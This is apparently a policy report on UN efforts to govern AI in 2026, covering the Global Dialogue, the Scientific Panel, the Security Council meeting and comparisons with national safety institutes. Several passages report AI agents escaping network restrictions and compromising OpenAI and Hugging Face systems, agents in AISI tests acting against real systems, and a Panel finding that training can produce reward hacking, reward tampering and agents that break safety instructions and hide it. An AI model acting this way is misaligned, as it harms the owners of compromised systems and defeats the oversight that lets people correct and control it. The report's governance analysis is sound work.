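- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
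- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to look for interoperable approaches.

Governments are unlikely to object to any of the four areas. They roughly match the Dialogue's themes, but only interoperability remains from the safety theme. They do not mention testing models, frontier AI, loss of control or the safety institutes, and they leave out Costa Rica's list with its 2027 deadline.

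According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to include red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. None of these appears among the areas of convergence, although UNESCO's members had already rejected social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021.

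The summary is mild because the co-chairs wrote down what they had heard, and governments did not negotiate or adopt the result. This let every country speak freely, including the United States, which might have stayed away from a negotiation. But because no government has accepted the summary, a diplomat who quotes it in a later dispute can expect to be told that it was only the view of two ambassadors.

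Opinions of the meeting were mixed. At a discussion later in July at Brookings, a Washington think tank, several participants were optimistic about it, and more than one called it the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the Dialogue abstract.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) saw the most promise in the closing session, which the organisers called a "Dialogue of Dialogues" and where participants compared the results of the other discussions. It suggested that smaller groups of willing countries could pool computing power or agree on standards for things like deepfake detection, with the UN connecting their work. Chatham House accepted that this would not constrain the United States or China, but thought it could help other countries avoid choosing between incompatible systems. It endorsed Costa Rica's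 list as technical work that governments could do despite their rivalries.

Chatham House went too far in comparing this approach to the UN's aviation and health agencies. Those agencies were created by treaties and can adopt rules with legal force, which the Dialogue cannot. The comparison is more useful for showing how much authority this approach would lack.

### The road to New York

The second Dialogue will be held in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea is a member of the Network, so Cha's government can tell him what the institutes have learned about comparing tests.

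Williams and Cha have the harder task of reaching the "common understandings" that the Assembly asked for. Costa Rica's five items would be a practical place to start. Agreeing on the meaning of "high-risk" would help more than another statement that AI should benefit everyone. But Bogantes did not say who should draft the shared terms or compare the classifications, and the Dialogue has no technical staff. Governments will have to assign this work soon if they want to discuss a draft in May.

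The Dialogue has no mandate beyond the New York session, as participants at the Brookings discussion pointed out, so its future depends on the Compact's review.

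## Calls for an international institution and the opposition to them, September to December 2026

In July 2026 the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue left frontier AI out of their four areas of convergence. By the end of September the Security Council had held a meeting on the subject, and the leaders of Finland and Norway were asking UN members to consider a new international institution. The main cause was an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

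AI was also a main topic of the General Assembly's annual debate in late September. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The delegations disagreed about who should control AI.

### The Panel's first thematic brief

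The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, the day before world leaders began their speeches. The Panel had no right to inspect company records, so it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, an investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research.

In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He said all three had now come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The agents were in fact still being tested, but the systems they broke into at Hugging Face belonged to a working business.

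Part of the explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried about how developers train agents. Developers reward an agent for good results, but it can learn to collect the reward without doing what they wanted, either by exploiting a flaw in the task (reward hacking) or by interfering with the scoring (reward tampering). The Panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

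The two explanations call for different remedies. If poor cybersecurity was the main cause, developers can isolate their test systems better, which is fairly cheap. If training produced the unwanted goals, better isolation will help only until agents learn to plan around it. The Panel considered the second explanation more serious and did not settle whether today's safeguards will work on agents that understand them.

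The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It found that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones. This caution suits the evidence, since one incident shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. The Panel was bolder in parts of its press release, writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one case, even with other research behind it.

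As its mandate requires, the Panel made no recommendations. It described methods from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. It also noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN that phrase usually means states acting together, through the Security Council, against a threat to any of them, so the Panel came close to saying who should be responsible for AI safety.

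Some Panel members also objected to how people talk about the risk. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, claimed that the people building AI thought it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people treated AI risk either as killer robots or as unimportant. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. Barral's employer has an interest in calmer language, but Ressa and Bengio do not work for an AI developer, and Bengio has warned about severe risks for years.

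The day the brief was released, Guterres encouraged outside experts, "including from frontier AI labs & safety institutes", to engage with the Panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Their input could help with the Panel's main weakness, its dependence on what others choose to disclose.

However, an institute that accepts the invitation would still be bound by its confidentiality promises to developers. The British institute is the most likely to accept, because its staff already help run the secretariat of Bengio's other report. The American centre is much less likely to accept, because its government voted against the Panel's membership.

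### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Also on 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Leaders or senior officials from at least 18 other countries endorsed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Nine of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

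Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU belong to the Network, so the initiative has support in half of the Network's members. Asianet Newsable did not name Britain or France among the endorsers, or the United States and China, where most developers of advanced models are based.

The signatories made three sets of requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
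- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

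Testing before deployment, as companies were asked to do, would not have prevented the incident that made the subject urgent, because the agents broke out while OpenAI was still training and testing them. A rule to prevent such an escape would have to cover how developers contain their models during tests. A company also cannot make testing mandatory for other companies, so governments would have to pass laws requiring it.

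Someone also needs to define and measure the capability thresholds. A threshold might be the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help. The signatories have not said whether AISI's December result, in which two OpenAI models took over a hardened but undefended network, should bring states together. An institution that acted on thresholds would depend on the institutes for its measurements or have to hire similar experts.

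The signatories only want UN members to "explore" an institution, so a government could endorse the Call without agreeing to inspections. That probably helped attract countries as different as Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya. Guterres welcomed the initiative and repeated the request in his own statement.

### The Security Council meets on frontier AI

The Security Council had discussed AI before, mostly because the country holding its monthly presidency chose the subject. Britain held the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea made AI the main event of its presidency in September 2025. At that meeting, Somalia and Sierra Leone said that AI's uneven spread left vulnerable countries at risk, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

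France called the meeting of 23 September 2026. It was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France had to show that the subject concerned international peace and security, so it argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

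Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and said that the development of AI capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that he urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when countries also had to regulate a technology to benefit from it safely. He also mentioned the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although members of the Panel had asked two days earlier for less language of that kind.

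Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, made a more limited case. He agreed with technology leaders who were telling governments not to leave the prevention of disasters to companies. He said governments should make sure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and should prepare better for accidents. Britain will put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

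The United States opposed any global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it "should focus on sharing best practices to build domestic capacity", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, that each country's representatives should make laws for their own people, and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

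Kratsios did not reject testing. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported that he pointed to American work with developers on evaluating new models, which is mainly the US centre's job. The American position allows for the Network, which has no binding authority, but not for an institution that could decide whether an American company's model is safe enough.

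Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, which dpa-AFX took as a reference to the United States. He warned that rival blocs would develop incompatible technical standards, endangering everyone's security. His main examples of cooperation were open-source models and shared technology, which would benefit countries trying to catch up and would not require China to let anyone inspect its developers.

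Russia's deputy ambassador took a position close to the American one. He said that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He also said that any international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus.

### What Bengio and the company heads asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also spoke. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast and accurate system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new threats. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country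 could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common testing standards and ways to verify what states and companies claim.

Large developers have a self-interested reason to ask for rules, since they can afford to comply and smaller rivals may not be able to. But their proposals would also expose them to more scrutiny, and they could already carry out two of them without the UN, by publishing incident reports in a common format and warning each other about new threats.

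Delangue was the least worried about powerful AI itself. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have much stronger AI than everyone else, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hugging Face hosts open models, so this view also suits its business. But he had a good example from his own company, which relied partly on a Chinese model to defend itself against the OpenAI agents' attack because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Rules that make models refuse dangerous requests can also hinder people defending against an attack.

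Bengio went further than the companies. He called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*), which would require developers to get official permission. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", although the Panel's brief had given no timing.

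In July he had explained that the Panel avoids recommendations because they would politicise its work. A co-chair may hold personal opinions, but newspapers introduced him by his UN title, and governments that distrust the Panel are unlikely to separate his opinions from his role. It would be safer for him to leave advocating specific policies to others while he holds the post.

### An incident channel between the United States and China

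The day after the Council met, Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

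With a channel like this, neither government has to admit inspectors, and each can decide what to report. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network and Beijing mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack.

A channel between Washington and Beijing does much less for other countries. On the day of the Council meeting, Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached files that were not public. The channel would not have given Canberra any warning. It also works only if companies tell their own governments about incidents in time, and there is no agreed definition of an incident yet.

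### The November vote

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites a UN press release that gives the result as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, give 42 abstentions. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because abstentions don't count towards whether a resolution passes.

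The draft has 13 paragraphs. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and calls for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

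Much of this repeats what the Assembly had already adopted without a vote. The objections were mainly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking for itself, Australia and New Zealand, also made procedural objections. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain, which voted against the text, objected that it lacked consensus.

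Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. Dmitry Chumakov, its deputy ambassador, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Brazil, China, India and Mexico voted in favour, and Mexico asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

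Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue in May 2027.

The vote is a poor guide to which countries want the UN to govern AI, because countries voted the same way for different reasons. Norway, which had launched the Call for Control two months earlier, voted against the draft, as did the United States, which wants no international institution. Many of the other opponents had supported the Panel in February. They probably voted against the draft partly because Russia sponsored it, since few Western governments want to back a Russian text during the war in Ukraine. Some countries that voted in favour want access to technology more than they want safety standards.

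The vote still did some damage. The Assembly had created both bodies by consensus in August 2025, but fifteen months later its members split over a text supporting them. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue now have to find "common understandings" among the same governments. At the start of December, the full Assembly was due to vote on the draft later that month. All 193 members also sit on the committee, so the result will probably be similar.

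### The case for an international institution

The best argument for an institution is that AI failures cross borders and each government sees only some of them. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and a safety institute in Canberra could not have stopped an agent running on an American company's computers. If companies reported incidents to one place, specialists could see when failures in different countries had the same cause. This argument supports international incident reporting more clearly than it supports international inspections.

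Inspection has a different justification. A developer that slows down to make its models safer loses ground to rivals that do not, and it cannot reliably find out what they are doing. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Governments have the same problem, since neither the United States nor China will accept limits on its developers if the other can secretly ignore them. Independent verification could make an agreement possible between countries that don't trust each other, as it has in arms control.

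Kratsios's objection about understanding is the strongest argument against an international institution. A new body staffed mainly by diplomats would write poor standards, and the Panel found that most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It makes sense to train evaluators before writing rules for them to enforce. But building this expertise separately in nearly 200 countries would take far longer than pooling it, and small countries may never manage it alone. National expertise and an international body could support each other.

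The American fear of authoritarian influence is also reasonable. If every state had an equal vote, a majority could impose rules that no leading developer's government accepted. Governments have dealt with this before. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Statute reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could do the same for the leading AI countries, but that would seat China beside the United States. It would also give Pakistan and others, who already complain that a few states write the standards, another reason to object.

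Speed is a harder problem. A Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Security Council in November that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes. Governments took 17 months to appoint the members of a scientific panel after agreeing on it. An institution could not wait for governments to negotiate each response, so they would have to agree in advance on what its staff may do on their own.

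### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Barrot's comparison suggests the IAEA as a model. In 2024, the Advisory Body decided against proposing a similar agency, partly because AI is easier to hide, but the comparison still helps in working out what inspectors would need.

AI inspectors would first need access. In a country without nuclear weapons, the government declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the records against what is there and use seals and cameras between visits. For AI, computing power is a partial equivalent of nuclear material. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and most computing power is in the hands of the United States and China. Inspectors could probably find out where developers train the biggest models, so detection may be easier than the Advisory Body suggested.

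Trained models are harder to track than uranium because a developer can copy a model file and run it elsewhere. Inspectors also could not have learned what the OpenAI agents were doing by counting chips. They would have needed records of each step the agents took, and someone able to read them.

Secrecy makes such access difficult. The IAEA keeps what its inspectors learn confidential, and countries can shield sensitive equipment from view during some visits. With AI, inspectors need to examine the model, which is itself the secret. Its weights are worth stealing, and a detailed account of how agents escaped their restrictions could help someone repeat the escape.

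An international AI body could avoid part of this problem by working like the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation. That agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines and leaves the inspection of aircraft to them. An AI body could similarly examine a national institute's methods, staff and independence without needing access to any AI model. Most countries, however, have no institute to audit.

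Enforcement would be weak under either design. The IAEA cannot punish a country, but it can report a violation to the Security Council, and its report on Iran in 2006 led to sanctions that year. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later. For AI, the United States and China could veto Security Council action in the cases that matter most.

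Governments that control large markets have more leverage. If the EU and the other supporters of the Call for Control required evidence of independent testing before a model went on sale, American and Chinese companies would have to provide it or lose customers. The requirement would not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally.

The nuclear comparison fails because an AI inspectorate would need the consent of the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, the permanent members of the Security Council, keep nuclear weapons. It does not oblige them to accept inspections, although each has volunteered some of its civilian sites. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, because they have most of the frontier models. A promise from Kenya or Latvia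 not to build a dangerous model would not make people much safer.

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to consent soon. The United States has refused outright. Trump says it is ahead "by a lot", and a government that believes this sees little to gain from limits. China has supported international governance in general terms, but nobody has yet asked it to admit inspectors to its laboratories.

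Fear of an accident could change both positions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a first treaty limiting nuclear tests that summer. The American and Chinese incident channel may be a similar start, but the test treaty worked partly because each side could detect the other's larger explosions from a distance, which nobody can do with a dangerous AI model.

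An institution does not have to do everything at once, and its possible tasks differ a good deal in difficulty:

| | Collecting incident reports | Setting testing standards | Inspecting developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Reports from companies or governments | Experts and testing experience | Data centres, models and records of what agents did |
| Secrecy | Reports can omit technical details | Test questions may need protection | The model itself is a commercial and security secret |
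| Enforcement | National laws can require reports | Regulators and buyers can adopt the standards | Depends on a Security Council where both leading powers have a veto |
| Consent of the United States and China | Already agreed between the two of them, in a limited form | American support for shared practices, but not for binding rules | American refusal; Chinese position untested |

Incident reporting is the obvious place to start. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and the signatories of the Call for Control asked for it, and Costa Rica had put it on its list in July. A reporting system would not require a treaty, and a small staff could run it. Companies might still hide embarrassing failures, so national laws would have to require reports and protect employees who make them.

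No government has yet taken on designing such a system. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and the Call has no secretariat or deadline. Britain could take up the work during its G20 presidency, since the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. But the G20 has no permanent staff, and most of the countries that asked for a voice in Geneva are not members.

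## Who does what: UN bodies and national institutes compared

The UN and the AI safety institutes mostly do different jobs. The institutes test models and develop better ways to test them, while UN bodies review and discuss evidence and write guidance and standards. The UN needs the institutes for independent evidence on frontier models, because much of the other evidence comes from the companies that build them. The institutes can do their daily work without the UN, but most countries have no part in that work.

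As of December 2026, the main bodies compare like this:

| | Members | Subject matter | Access to unreleased models | Output | Speed | Legal force | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | 40 independent experts | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI | No right to it | Annual report and shorter briefs | Months | None | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
| The Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Governance of civilian AI | None | Co-chairs' summary; "common understandings" due in 2027 | Two days a year | None | No secure funding for poorer countries to take part |
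| UNESCO and ITU | Nearly every state | Ethics (UNESCO) and technical standards (ITU) | None | Guidance, country assessments, standards | Months for an assessment, years for a global text | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Members' contributions and donations |
| A typical institute | One government's staff | Severe risks from frontier models | By agreement with developers | Test results, methods, advice to ministers | Weeks | None, except at the EU AI Office | National budget |
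| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Methods for testing models | None as a group | Joint exercises and guidance | Months to a year | None | Members' own budgets |

### Where the differences matter

Broad membership is the UN's clearest advantage. Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. He must have meant "debate" narrowly, because nearly every country had a vote on UNESCO's Recommendation in 2021. But the figure is close to the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found to be outside the main initiatives.

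The UN has moved closer to the institutes' subject matter but kept its broader meaning of "safe". On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. One roundtable covered evaluations, incidents and preparedness, and the other covered access, language and culture. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local context. A ministry worried about a biased hiring program will still get more help from UNESCO's questionnaire than from AISI.

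The most important difference between UN bodies and national institutes is access to unreleased models, which allows testers to find a dangerous ability before the public can use it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No UN body has tested any. However, few other national institutes have AISI's level of access, and developers can withdraw it.

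The institutes are also faster. The Panel published its brief on AI agents about two months after the OpenAI incident ended, which is quick for the UN, but the first and second Dialogues will be ten months apart. In a shorter period, between April and December 2026, the best models AISI had tested went from beating a small, weakly defended network to beating a hardened one.

UN bodies and national institutes differ little in legal force, since only the AI Office can order a company to do anything. A Network guideline and a UNESCO recommendation both depend on a regulator or a large buyer to adopt them.

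Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does. The British government has also added £500 million in its Budget. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says this is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give a breakdown.

A UN laboratory on the British scale would cost around $80 million a year. That is less than 3 percent of the $3 billion Guterres wants for his AI fund, so cost alone doesn't explain why the UN has no laboratory. Developers would also have to hand over unreleased models to an organisation in which every government has a say, and the American and Chinese governments would have to let them.

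### A British test, and who can use it

The two OpenAI models that AISI reported on in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened but undefended simulated network called "Zero Energy". They did so without human help, whereas an earlier OpenAI model never succeeded, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Very few organisations could have run this test. AISI needed versions of the models without their cyber safeguards, which it could get only with OpenAI's help. It also needed a realistic network with no deliberately planted entry point. Its staff spent five months designing, building and securing one, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and they consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The American centre could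 probably have done the same, since it has agreements with developers and can draw on other agencies' specialists. The EU AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model but would need a comparable test network. No UN body has the models, network or staff to run such a test.

AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, though it expects to. The result therefore gives no reason to think that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

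OpenAI knew about the test early because it had to supply the models. AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks of AI, and the government published the letter the next day. Burnham then told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point. AISI announced the Zero Energy result late on 1 December, and the NCSC published accompanying advice.

The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had already been available for two weeks. OpenAI said this version had stricter limits and required separate approval for cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian. Other governments found out when the newspapers did, unless Britain warned them privately. Britain had no duty to tell them or the UN any sooner.

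The Panel can now read AISI's paper like anyone else. It could issue a thematic brief or use the result in its first full report, due before the second Dialogue in May 2027. Its members may also ask AISI's staff for an informal explanation, but they have no right to the transcripts, which they would need to judge how much the test resembled a real attack. The Panel may not use the result, since it left AISI's April test of Mythos Preview out of its Preliminary Report. By May, newer models will probably have replaced both of OpenAI's.

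A government without an institute can use the NCSC's advice straight away. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* summarised it as taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing weaknesses within hours, disconnecting old systems that nobody can maintain, and keeping tested backups. None of this advice is new or requires access to a frontier model.

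It does require people. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but that is less reassuring for a hospital in a country without one.

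The government also cannot learn from a British report whether the model could break into the country's tax office computer systems, or whether the public version's safeguards work as well in the national language as in English. It could ask OpenAI or pay a private evaluator, but a small country has little leverage over the company and few staff to check the evaluator's work.

Mottley suggested that governments use their purchasing power. Berliner Zeitung reported that she wanted them to buy only AI that they can switch off, and wanted developers to pay if their agents hack a bank in Barbados. An off switch is a sensible contract term for a chatbot in a ministry, but it does nothing about an agent that attacks from a computer in another country, which is the danger AISI was testing for.

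### Where they overlap

The most visible overlap is in summarising the science. The Panel's reports and the International AI Safety Report both do this, as does AISI's trends report. Some duplication is useful, because a second group may notice what the first missed. But unlike the other two, the trends report is based on tests by AISI's own staff, so the Panel could rely on it more and spend its own time on matters that AISI does not study, such as education and small languages.

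Duplication is riskier with evaluation standards. The Network published guidance for evaluators in 2026. ISO, IEC and ITU also write AI standards, and in 2021 UNESCO's members asked for measurable levels of safety. In Bridgetown, Guterres called for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A week later, Burnham's office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

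AISI has more relevant experience than most of these organisations, so it makes sense for it to write a first draft. But a draft from one government, presented to a group of large economies, is close to what Pakistan complained about in Geneva. With little effort, Britain could partly answer this complaint by also sending the draft to the co-chairs of the next Dialogue and letting other governments comment before it is final.

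The UN's capacity-building mostly helps countries use and govern AI, while the institutes offer less help, but more of it concerns testing. The UN's network for cooperation on AI skills now has 27 centres in five regions, and UNESCO and UNDP assess how ready countries are for AI. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as well as a collection of ready-made tests and a guide to its engineering methods, all listed on its blog. A university in Accra, for example, can download these tools and test an open-weight model without asking permission.

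Evaluators need training to use the institutes' software, and the 27 UN centres could provide it. This would connect the two efforts without a new treaty or much money. There are no public plans for such training.

### What nobody does yet

No international body receives reports of serious AI incidents from companies or governments worldwide. The United States and China have their own channel, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Neither arrangement requires anyone to inform countries outside it, such as Australia or Barbados. Governments accepted such a duty in public health long ago. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

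An incident at AISI shows why such a system should cover testers as well as developers. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access so that they had the same tools as an attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it on real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had restricted internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It then resumed most of the work.

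This was good practice that other institutes can learn from. But AISI itself chose to disclose the incident and decided when it was safe to resume. An institute with a more nervous minister might not have disclosed it.

The second gap is testing for countries without an institute. Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. This could become the most useful offer any institute has made, but he did not say who qualifies, who pays, or whether AISI would run tests on request. The terms matter because a company that lets the British government examine its model has not necessarily agreed to share the results with 190 other governments. AISI could test open-weight models and train foreign evaluators without the developers' permission, so these parts of the offer are the most likely to work.

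The third gap concerns China, which takes part in the UN's work but not in the Network's joint tests, so the British and American institutes examine its models from outside. In July they jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models.

That lead is short. In another study that month, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, someone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra in the spring or summer of 2027 and remove its safeguards. The trend may not hold for tasks as hard as Zero Energy, but if it does, Chinese developers' decisions about what to release will matter to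 network defenders in every country. The institutes have no regular way to discuss those decisions with their Chinese counterparts.

The UN is the obvious place for that conversation because China prefers to deal with AI there. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the US or China had committed to Guterres and Mottley's Bridgetown appeal, although HeadTopics expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

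### Linking the institutes to the UN

Personal connections are the only working link between the UN bodies and the national institutes. Bengio has a leading role in both scientific reports, and AISI's staff support him on one of them. A Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's science agency, comes from an organisation that helped with one of the Network's joint exercises. The Bridgetown summit coincided with the Panel's second meeting, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), and the organisers also expected heads of safety institutes to come. Personal links take little time or effort and need no negotiation, but they can disappear when people leave. Bengio's term on the Panel ends in February 2029, and his successor may not know anyone at AISI.

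A formal arrangement for the institutes to send evidence to the Panel is only a proposal. Governments left it out of the Panel's mandate in 2025, and nobody in the Geneva session took up Rebecca Finlay's version of it. No government has agreed to supply the evidence, though Finlay (2026) may be right when she writes in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks is "already in our hands".

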